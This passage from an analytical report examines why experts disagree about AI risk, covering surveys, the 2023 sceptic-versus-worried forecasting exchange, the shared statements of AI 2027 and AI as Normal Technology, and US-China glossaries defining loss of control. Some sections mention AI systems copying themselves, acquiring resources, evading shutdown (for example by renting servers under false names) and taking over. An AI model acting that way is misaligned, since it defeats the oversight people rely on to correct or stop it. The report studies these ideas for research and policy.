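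Some respondents also replace the definition they are given. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts about human-level AI, defined as AI that could do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person. Participants often called the definition dumb, said which one they preferred and answered about that instead. The interviewer could record this, but a respondent who does the same in an online survey only enters a year, so the change of definition goes unrecorded.

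### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind people's views of risk, with AGI defined throughout as AI systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Field asked 111 people, mostly academic researchers, how far they agreed with nine statements.

| Statement | Agreed |
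| --- | --- |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and the same was true of the last two statements. Field concludes that experts divide into two world views, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

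The correlations don't show two separate camps, though. At least a fifth of respondents must have said both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, because 43% and 77% add up to 120%. These people don't clearly belong to either camp. Field also drew links between beliefs with correlations as low as 0.25, which means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

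Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from real disagreement. Of the participants familiar with *scalable oversight* (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the beliefs may have come first. Field also randomly assigned participants one of four short articles, three of which warned about advanced technology. None clearly changed their views. This is only weak evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

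The sample was also small and self-selected. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Safety researchers made up only 9.3% of respondents, roughly ten people, and most came from the fellowship programme that supported the study.

The survey also doesn't show whether the two views are about the same machines. If one respondent thinks of a chatbot and another thinks of a system that runs a company for months, they could disagree about turning "AI" off without disagreeing about either system. One participant complained that people wrongly assume warnings of catastrophe are only about language models. Field could test this by describing both systems and asking everyone about each. If the two groups still disagreed about whether people could turn off the system that runs a company, their dispute would be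 factual. Researchers looked for disagreements of this kind in a 2023 project with sceptics and worried experts, which the next section covers.

### How security experts rank shared terminology

Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank harmonised terminology against other work on AI security. It missed the top ten for importance and ranked no higher than seventh for cost-effectiveness. The experts ranked a public collection of security tools and guidance as the most cost-effective project.

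A glossary could rank low for importance and higher for cost-effectiveness, because it is cheap. Suppose a glossary brings 2 units of benefit for $100,000 and a tamper-proof chip brings 50 units for $10 million. The chip does 25 times as much good, but the glossary does four times as much per dollar. A funder with $100,000 should choose the glossary, but one with $10 million can't expect a hundred glossaries to bring a hundred times the benefit.

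The rankings come from interviews and a workshop in which experts judged what would help. Nobody measured whether people with a common vocabulary disagreed less. The exercise had so few contributors that it was closer to a consultation than a survey of the whole field. Some authors also work for companies that could profit from the paper's recommendations, and they disclose this. This is a bigger concern for the project ranked second for cost-effectiveness, specifications for testing AI security by simulated attack, because one of those companies sells such tests.

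## Structured exchanges between opponents on AI risk

Survey respondents can't ask people who gave the opposite answer what they meant. In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents examine their disagreement together. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a forum post, credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with the term and describes the aim as reaching a shared belief. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes a method in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. Designing such tests is easier than reaching a shared belief, because the scientists only have to agree in advance on what each result would mean.

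Opponents in a structured exchange also have to agree on terms. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) tested three hypotheses about political ideology and rigid beliefs in two studies with 6,181 people in total. "Rigid" could mean many things, so the studies measured it only by how little people updated their beliefs in line with evidence. Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will wipe out humanity, so opponents on that subject have compared forecasts and arguments instead.

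### Kahneman and Klein on expert intuition

Kahneman worked for several years with an opponent, the psychologist Gary Klein, on when to trust an expert's hunch. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of one workable plan and carried it out without comparing alternatives. He also admired nurses who could detect infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman, by contrast, had assessed candidates for officer training early in his career, in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

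Kahneman and Klein pointed out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that these observations don't contradict each other, because the two men had been generalising from different experts. They split "expert intuition" by how people acquire it, and concluded that a hunch reflects real skill only if the environment contains reliable cues to what will happen and the expert has had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

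| Hunch | Are there reliable cues? | Could the expert learn them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A nurse senses that a newborn has an infection | Yes | Yes, from many sick babies |
| A firefighter judges a burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding | Probably | No, because such fires are too rare |
| A trader predicts the price of a share | Hardly any, since the price already reflects public information | No |
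| A doctor around 1900 predicts typhoid after feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands | Misleading ones, since he was infecting them | He learned the wrong lesson |

People in one profession can be expert at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud, so the question "Are auditors experts?" has no single answer. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a hunch is right.

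Kahneman and Klein therefore resolved most of their dispute, though they still had different guesses about how often intuition fails. When an organisation resists replacing human judgement with a formula, Kahneman usually sees an obstacle to overcome, while Klein sees a reason to doubt the formula. Klein still strongly disliked the word "bias". They describe their sharpest differences as emotional rather than intellectual.

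The split may only partly explain why Kahneman and Klein agreed. They had expected to disagree about many issues, but when they met they agreed most of the time. They didn't publish separate verdicts on particular cases from before the project, so we can't tell how much they already agreed. They also wanted to understand each other, and they could draw on decades of research into which experts do well. Opponents on AI risk have no such record for events in 2100. Kahneman and Klein class long-term political forecasting, like stock-picking, as a task where reliable hunches can't develop.

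### Sceptics and worried experts in 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a similar exchange on AI risk in April and May 2023. In its tournament the year before, the median AI expert had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Neither group had persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't engaged with each other's arguments, so the institute recruited a smaller group for a longer discussion.

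*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week exchange, in four main parts, between 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had given extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI, and the institute expected each of them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%.

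1. Each participant forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.
2. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Most of these questions had to have an answer by 2030.
3. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions that participants spent about ten minutes on, and developed four questions for about an hour's work each.
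4. For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and their forecast of catastrophe if it was. The researchers worked out what each forecast implied if the answer was no.

Everyone defined existential catastrophe the same way, as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable if, for at least a million years starting before 2100, either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million.

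This definition is exact but narrow. If AI killed 99% of humanity and the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, the event wouldn't count. A future in which eight billion people live comfortably but have permanently lost all power over their affairs wouldn't count either, though AI Impacts had included that outcome in its question about extinction. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI could therefore give a low forecast.

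| | Sceptics | Worried group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Average forecast at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Average forecast at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their average fell, so they didn't clearly move in either direction. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the discussion seems to have caused little of this. Three of the six mentioned the response to AI from governments and the public, which had grown quickly after GPT-4's release that March. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which the definition left out, so that person may have been just as worried as before.

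Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The worried group knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and the sceptics knew that the worried group thought nobody knew how to give an advanced AI safe goals. Some participants did complain that the other side had misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer to reach.

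These forecasts are more than three years old, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would think today. The design is still useful evidence of what a shared definition can do for committed opponents.

### How much the short-term questions explained

The best crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues considered all 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant. This question would reduce disagreement the most for 49 of them, counting its quick and longer versions together. For the median pair, it would remove about 5% of the disagreement.

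We can see where that figure comes from by looking at the median pair, who took part under the names Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, worried | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |

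To average the two possible gaps, the researchers needed one probability for "yes". They took a kind of midpoint between Blake's and Yael's, which was 22.2%:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is 1 point, or a little under 5%, less than today's gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report 5.35% because they measure the distance between forecasts on a logarithmic scale.

The choice of probability matters a great deal. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is

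0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 ≈ 22.7 points

which is no change at all. This isn't a coincidence. If Yael's forecasts are consistent, she can't expect new evidence to make her less worried on average, because she would then already be less worried. And Blake hardly moves whatever the answer is. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. So the pair should expect to converge only to the extent that Yael has overestimated how likely METR is to find these abilities. If METR does find them, the gap gets wider.

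Sceptics could hardly have predicted larger changes in their own estimates, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that 2030 is a long way from 2100, and that they may have missed better questions. They didn't ask what would happen if several of the events occurred together.

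The wording of the best crux was also open to interpretation. One sceptic noted that a model might show the three abilities only weakly ("Yes, but only barely"). A worried participant said that his forecast varied massively with what counted as resisting shutdown. A model that rents servers from several companies under different names would be hard to switch off, but much less alarming than one that breaks into guarded data centres. If the sceptics imagined the first and the worried group the second, they were forecasting different events. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. In this report's terms, the two groups would then have had a hidden disagreement about the meaning of a question that was meant to locate their disagreement.

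The instruction to forecast catastrophe "conditional on" an event was ambiguous too. A strict US law on AI, for example, might reduce the risk, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for Congress to act. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants took such signs into account, so a higher forecast didn't mean that they thought the law would do harm.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises of such arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Participants in the exchange used one fixed definition and made many factual forecasts, but some of their most interesting differences were causal. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would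 do the opposite, and four saw no effect. In both groups, some took such growth as evidence that people could control very powerful AI, and others as evidence that dangerous AI was coming. Participants could therefore agree on what "growth" meant, and even on whether it would happen, and still disagree just as much about the risk.

The two groups also differed in how much they trusted AI safety researchers. The question that would most increase disagreement for the median pair was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. The worried group would take such a change very seriously, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts.

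### A wider outcome and a longer period

A participant suggested asking about other bad outcomes, and the two groups were much closer on some of them. The institute's longer list included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human wellbeing to below 4 out of 10, each caused by AI or its misuse.

| Outcome | Sceptics | Worried group | Gap | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
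| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 points | 167 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 points | 32 |
| Any outcome on the longer list, before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27 points | 4.6 |
| Any outcome on the longer list, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |

The institute changed both the severity of the outcomes and the time period it asked about. Including less extreme outcomes made the two groups' forecasts closer as a ratio but further apart in percentage points. Extending the period made them closer on both measures. The worried group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the next thousand years. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

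That looks like located disagreement, since much of the dispute over whether AI would do terrible harm became one over when. The institute helped narrow it further with a second definition, of powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the worried group 88%. The two groups therefore mostly agreed about whether AI would become that capable this century, but disagreed about what would happen next. Sceptics expected delays because some tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind, and companies or governments might decide not to deploy the systems.

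The agreement on 30% and 40% may be partly a matter of wording. For the period before 2100, the worried group put the chance of AI deliberately causing extinction at 12%, and the sceptics put it at 0.02%. But the sceptics put the chance of people misusing AI in a way that greatly reduces human wellbeing at 4%, twice the worried group's 2%. If the forecasts for later centuries follow the same pattern, the two groups gave similar probabilities for a list of disasters but had different disasters in mind. Someone deciding what research to fund would need to know which disasters each group meant.

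The groups also differed less over values than their names suggest. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. These two may have agreed with the worried group about what to do, but the exchange wasn't designed to measure that.

### Selection and the missing comparison group

The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. It also chose mostly superforecasters for one side and only domain experts for the other, which makes it hard to separate differences in opinion from differences in training. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved members of the worried group. Each side had 11 people, so its median is one person's forecast.

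The larger problem is that, without a comparison group, we can't tell how far the worried group's forecasts would have fallen in those eight weeks anyway, with AI in the news every day. A second set of participants could have made the same forecasts at the start and end without any discussion. To find out what the definition contributed, the institute would have needed a third set who discussed "catastrophe" for eight weeks without a definition. They might have argued about whether a takeover counts and never discussed economic growth, or they might have ended up just as far apart, for the same reasons.

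The exchange is still good evidence that a shared definition is not enough to make informed people agree, since one clear counterexample is sufficient. The participants had a precise definition, time, moderators and pay, and could explain each other's views, but they still disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to different starting points. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The institute's later article on belief updating in these debates, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

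### What the authors of two rival forecasts agree on

A less formal exchange began in July 2025 at a two-day workshop hosted by CSET. It involved contributors to two widely read publications from that April. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI systems that take over AI research and quickly become superhuman. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. At the workshop, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

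Carlini then drafted a joint essay, and the others revised it until it represented their views. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, contains 11 shared statements.

| Shared statement | What they still dispute |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Whether it stops being normal somewhat earlier |
| 2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal | How and when it could arise |
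| 3. AI will probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much that says about real work |
| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not come this decade | When both will change |
| 5. AI will be at least as important as the internet | Whether something far more important follows quickly |
| 6. Nobody has solved AI alignment | Whether other controls would be enough for strong AGI |
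| 7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems | Whether it might do so later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| 8. Transparency, audits and reporting are beneficial | Nothing stated |
| 9. Governments must be able to follow developments in AI | Nothing stated |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing stated |
| 11. A secret, rapid jump in AI capabilities would be bad | Whether automated AI research would cause such a jump |

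Opponents in one exchange first had to define "strong AGI", because different uses of the term had caused "substantial confusion". They settled on AI systems that learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. In their usage, *alignment* means training AI to behave in line with our values and expectations. They also had to specify what counts as failing to book a flight to Paris, and they hold AI to the standard of a human travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient time but wouldn't book a flight to London by accident.

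The second statement follows almost automatically from their definition of strong AGI, since a technology that can do nearly everything better than people, including any new jobs they might move into, is hardly normal. The agreement makes clear that Narayanan and Kapoor are not claiming such a machine would change little if it appeared next year, but it reveals little about either side's forecast.

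The fourth statement, that strong AGI probably won't come before 2029, covers much wider disagreement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, whose median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033, agreed with it "only barely". Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Someone who puts the chance of strong AGI before 2029 at 45% and someone who puts it at 1% can both say "probably not", but they would make very different plans.

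The statement about benchmarks has a similar weakness. The essay says that AI systems might outscore the best humans by 2027 or 2028, even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in its standard set-up in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). But both sides expected progress of this kind, so the result gives neither a strong reason to change its mind. The institute's forecasters also struggled to find events before 2030 that would settle their dispute. According to the essay, work on better measures was continuing.

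In statements 6, 7 and 11, the two sides agree on policy without settling the forecast. Both want alignment research and controls that work even if alignment fails. But Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider alignment essential. Both sides also want governments to watch for a secret jump in capabilities, though Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lack of real-world data and other limits to prevent one. Judges, in Sunstein's account, can similarly decide a case without settling the theory behind it. The essay is therefore useful to a legislator who wants to require audits now, but less useful to one who has to divide a budget between alignment research and other protections.

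A compromise date for strong AGI, such as 2050, would describe a future that neither side expects, because Narayanan and Kapoor envisage a different path to it rather than a later date on the same path. They consider strong AGI a joint property of a system and its environment. They think nobody will build it in a laboratory by making models larger, because it requires feedback from the real world, which limits the pace of progress. If it arrived within the next decade, they would conclude that their framework had failed or was no longer useful. If it came gradually, the framework might remain helpful, but they don't think anyone can reasonably foresee where that path ends.

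The same difference could make the definition of strong AGI fail on a real case. Suppose a company announces that its model meets every part of the definition, but nobody outside the company has used it. *AI 2027* might accept good test results as strong evidence, while Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that a laboratory can't show whether a system adapts as well as people do. Both sides would be relying on the wording they had agreed on. Nobody has asked them separately about such a case, and the essay doesn't record what each author would have said about the 11 statements before the meetings. We therefore can't tell how much of the agreement came from the discussion and how much already existed. These authors were also willing to write together, and more hostile opponents might not get that far.

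### RAND's proposal

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (RAND, March 2026), Predd, Baker and colleagues try to find common ground without bringing opponents together. They argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a form of coexistence with AI in which people keep "meaningful agency", and a global security system stable enough to give them time to build that coexistence. They hope this will turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies.

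The proposal leaves out the question the forecasters spent eight weeks on. People don't need to agree on the chance of extinction, or on when strong AGI will arrive, to want to keep their agency. Yuan (2026) introduces a Chinese version of the paper in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* and is most struck by its claim that the United States and China share an interest in preserving their capacity for self-determination. That seems likely, since it is hard to imagine a government saying the opposite. For the same reason, a government's support for the goal would be weak evidence of what it would accept in practice.

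"Meaningful agency" would need its own dimensions before anyone could use it to judge a policy. In the example of gradual disempowerment, operators can still switch off every AI system, but officials no longer understand the decisions they sign. Two people who support RAND's goals could still disagree about whether those officials have kept meaningful agency.

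## Definitions negotiated between governments and their experts

In October 2019, American and Chinese experts began meeting to discuss AI and national security. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing organise the meetings. They form a *Track II* dialogue, in which participants don't speak for their governments. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

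Early on, participants noticed that they had no shared definitions of important terms, which made it hard to understand each other's views precisely. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said at a public Brookings event in January 2025 that this was the reason for writing a glossary (*How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, 2025). Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, said that everyone had agreed on the need to manage AI's risks, but the question of which risks they meant kept coming up.

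### Two glossaries instead of one

In February 2024, the teams compared definitions of six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared what each government's agencies had already published because they didn't want a "lowest common denominator" that both could sign, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Each team then wrote its own glossary, and both came out in August 2024. In March 2025, each side added nine of the 20 terms the teams had proposed at a meeting in Munich, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). In January 2026, each side published a definition of *loss of control*.

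These are parallel glossaries, but people often describe them as one. Xu (2025) reported in the China Daily article *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* that the dialogue had produced a "shared glossary" with a common framework for both countries' experts. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, called it a "common glossary". But only the American experts compiled and reviewed the definitions that Brookings (2024) published, and they don't present them as official. An American diplomat who believed the press reports might quote one of these definitions to a Chinese colleague as one that both sides had accepted.

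Some participants hoped for a joint text. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, was encouraged that five nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2023), which came from a separate US-China dialogue, also recommends a single glossary, which linguists and other experts would write in English and Chinese and update regularly. It notes that people use some AI terms inconsistently even within each language.

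Parallel glossaries are quicker to write, and because neither side endorses the other's definitions, they can't create the false impression of agreement that a vague joint text might. But the American list has no notes on where the Chinese one differs or which differences would matter in a crisis, so readers have to work that out themselves.

### What each side counts as losing control

Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese text, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He found no established definition of loss of control over AI in Chinese publications, so he started from the ordinary meaning of "control" and split its loss into two dimensions: the system doesn't follow established rules or human intentions, and people can no longer manage it. Under his definition, an AI system is out of control if either it "fails to operate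 in accordance with human-intended objectives" or humans can't exercise "effective oversight and intervention".

The American definition has only the second dimension. It describes a context in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system" and includes misalignment only as one possible cause.

Suppose a navy uses an AI agent to plan deliveries. The agent sends fuel to the wrong port, and an officer notices and cancels the order within a minute. This is a loss of control in the Chinese definition because the agent didn't do what people intended. It isn't clearly one in the American definition because the officer could still oversee the agent and redirect it. (Apollo Research would call it a deviation.)

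| Case | Chinese text | American text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent sends fuel to the wrong port, and an officer cancels the order | Yes | Not clearly |
| Officers can watch the agent's orders but can't change or stop them | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "or" |
| The agent follows its instructions, but too fast for anyone to check | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "or" |
| Terrorists use a chatbot to learn how to make a weapon | Yes, under a separate clause | No |

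In the second and third cases, the word "or" is ambiguous in the same way as in the EU's Code of Practice. If loss of control requires losing both abilities, officers who can watch the agent but can't stop it haven't lost control, though the American experts probably didn't intend this. The Chinese definition avoids the problem because it requires both oversight and intervention for control, so losing either counts as loss of control.

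The difference could matter if the two governments promised to tell each other about every loss of control. Chinese officials who relied on Li's definition would expect a call about the fuel, but American officials wouldn't think to make one. After a year without calls, the Chinese might suspect the Americans of hiding something. Someone who had read both glossaries could predict this misunderstanding, and parallel glossaries are written for that purpose.

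But the disagreement about the fuel is partly about words. The American glossary also has the term *AI governability*, which includes the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch off a misbehaving system. An American expert could therefore say that the agent misbehaved but remained governable, and a Chinese expert could agree completely and still call the event a loss of control.

The clause about terrorists is further from American usage. Li takes it from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which warns about losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The knowledge is out of control, but the AI system may be doing exactly what its user asks. Americans would normally call this misuse. The Chinese text also recommends controls on how people use AI "so as to prevent misuse", but it puts both problems under one heading. If the two governments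 issued a joint statement against loss of control, the Chinese side might think it covered what chatbots tell people about chemical weapons, while the American side thought it covered only systems that nobody can stop.

The English version of this clause also has a mistake. It describes what may happen "without insufficient management", which literally means when management is sufficient, the opposite of the Chinese. Most readers will guess what the translator meant, but quoting the English in a negotiation could cause confusion, even though the mistake doesn't involve a difficult word like *ānquán*.

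Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law. A state has *overall control* of an armed group if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions, as well as paying for, training or equipping it. It has *effective control* of a particular act if it directly ordered that act. Under these tests, the navy had overall control of its AI agent, because it equipped the agent and planned its work, but it didn't have effective control of the mistaken delivery, because nobody ordered it.

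This separates control over a system in general from control over one thing the system does, a distinction that neither glossary's definition makes clearly. But lawyers use these tests to decide whether a state is responsible for what a group did, not whether the state could have stopped it, so a navy might be responsible for an agent it can't switch off.

Li's text doesn't represent every Chinese view, either. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has found many Chinese definitions of loss of control. The two glossaries are good evidence of what their writers mean but much weaker evidence of what a Chinese or American official would mean by the same words in an emergency.

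### Existential risk in numbers

The American team also gave a numerical definition of *existential risk*. It is the risk of an event that would do at least one of two things:

- permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or about 1.6 billion people; or
- immediately make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable, though not necessarily for good.

*Catastrophic risk* applies the same thresholds to a single nation. The glossary cites a book about American defence planning in the 1960s, so the thresholds seem to come from thinking about nuclear war.

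The definition is clear enough to apply, but it covers some unexpected cases. A disease that left a quarter of humanity permanently deaf would count as existential, and so would a computer failure that stopped half the world's infrastructure for a day, even if hardly anyone died. Both events would fall far short of the definition used by the sceptics and worried experts who compared forecasts in 2023, which was extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Someone who read their forecasts using the glossary's definition would badly misinterpret them.

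Setting the threshold as a percentage of each nation's population also gives odd results. In Iceland, permanent harm to about 80,000 people would count as catastrophic. In India, a disease that killed 200 million people, about 14% of the population, would not reach the threshold if enough of the infrastructure and environment stayed usable, though a government might still want to be told about it.

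A more exact definition also doesn't address objections to the emphasis on existential risk. In *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What is the greatest risk of AI?"), Dong argues that American talk of existential risks from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems and presents American companies as both sources of danger and essential partners in controlling it. She contrasts this with China's description of AI safety as a "global public good". She could accept the 20% threshold and still object to making existential risk the main subject of a meeting.

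### The order of events and their causes

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the event in January 2025, Kahl said this was one of the areas of agreement to emerge from the Track II dialogue, and that the participants were proud to see the presidents endorse it. Forrest went further and said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

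The order of events doesn't support Forrest's version.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Spring 2024 | Brookings reports that the two teams agree on human control of nuclear decisions |
| May 2024 | The two governments hold their first official talks on AI, in Geneva |
| August 2024 | The teams publish their glossaries |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi endorse human control of nuclear decisions |
| March 2025 | The teams publish nine more terms each |
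| January 2026 | The teams publish their definitions of loss of control |
| May 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi agree to start a new official dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | They agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents |

The experts had agreed about nuclear weapons months before they published any definitions, so publication can't have led to their agreement, and nobody has published evidence that it led to the presidents' agreement. The experts' work on terminology might still have helped, since they were already discussing the first six terms in February.

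The dialogue as a whole might have had more influence than the glossary, though the timing doesn't establish this either. The dialogue held fourteen rounds in 80 months, about one every six months, so almost any agreement between the two governments would come soon after a round. The principle was also easy to endorse, because few leaders would want to say publicly that a machine might start a nuclear war.

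Unofficial talks leave little evidence of their influence. David Edelman, an American participant, explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that experts can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". This helps participants speak freely, but it also means outsiders might never find out if an official used an idea from the dialogue.

Better definitions wouldn't have solved every problem in the official talks. Ryan Hass of Brookings called the one attempt at an AI dialogue under Biden "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they could achieve. According to an AFP report in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, little cooperation followed the nuclear statement until Trump and Xi took up AI in May 2026.

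The participants assessed the project more modestly than Forrest did. Xiao Qian thought they had built understanding and trust among the experts, but that political tension had limited their progress. Dong said that in discussing "meaningful human control", they were trying to map how technological traditions and attitudes to security shape each side's understanding, not just to reach a consensus. These are reasonable aims for a parallel glossary, but both speakers helped run the project, and neither gave an example of a misunderstanding it had prevented.

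Jacquelyn Schneider, another American participant, designed war games and scenarios in which AI caused an accident or an unintended escalation. She wrote some of them so that nobody could tell which country was involved. The games showed where the teams disagreed or misperceived each other. The teams could also have measured what the glossaries added by asking each participant whether a scenario was a loss of control, before and after reading the other side's definition. No such results seem to be public.

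### Joint lists with Europe and Russia

Other governments and experts have written joint lists, but there is no clear sign that a shared vocabulary leads to shared policy. The United States and the European Union published a single list of AI terms in 2023. They were allies with similar traditions of technical standards, which presumably made a common text easier to write. The EU then adopted its AI Act in 2024, while the United States passed no comparable federal law.

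American and Russian experts tried the same approach with cyber conflict. The EastWest Institute, an American think tank, and Moscow State University published joint definitions in 2011 and extended them in 2014. In 2013, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a direct line for cyber incidents. In 2016, the American government accused Russia of hacking to interfere with its presidential election. The timing of these events doesn't show that the definitions led to either the direct line or the hacking. At most, the Russian case shows that agreed definitions didn't prevent hostile acts between governments that had other reasons to commit them.

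### A dialogue with two names

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, their governments couldn't agree in public on what to call the subject of their talks. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had decided to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House named the new talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue.

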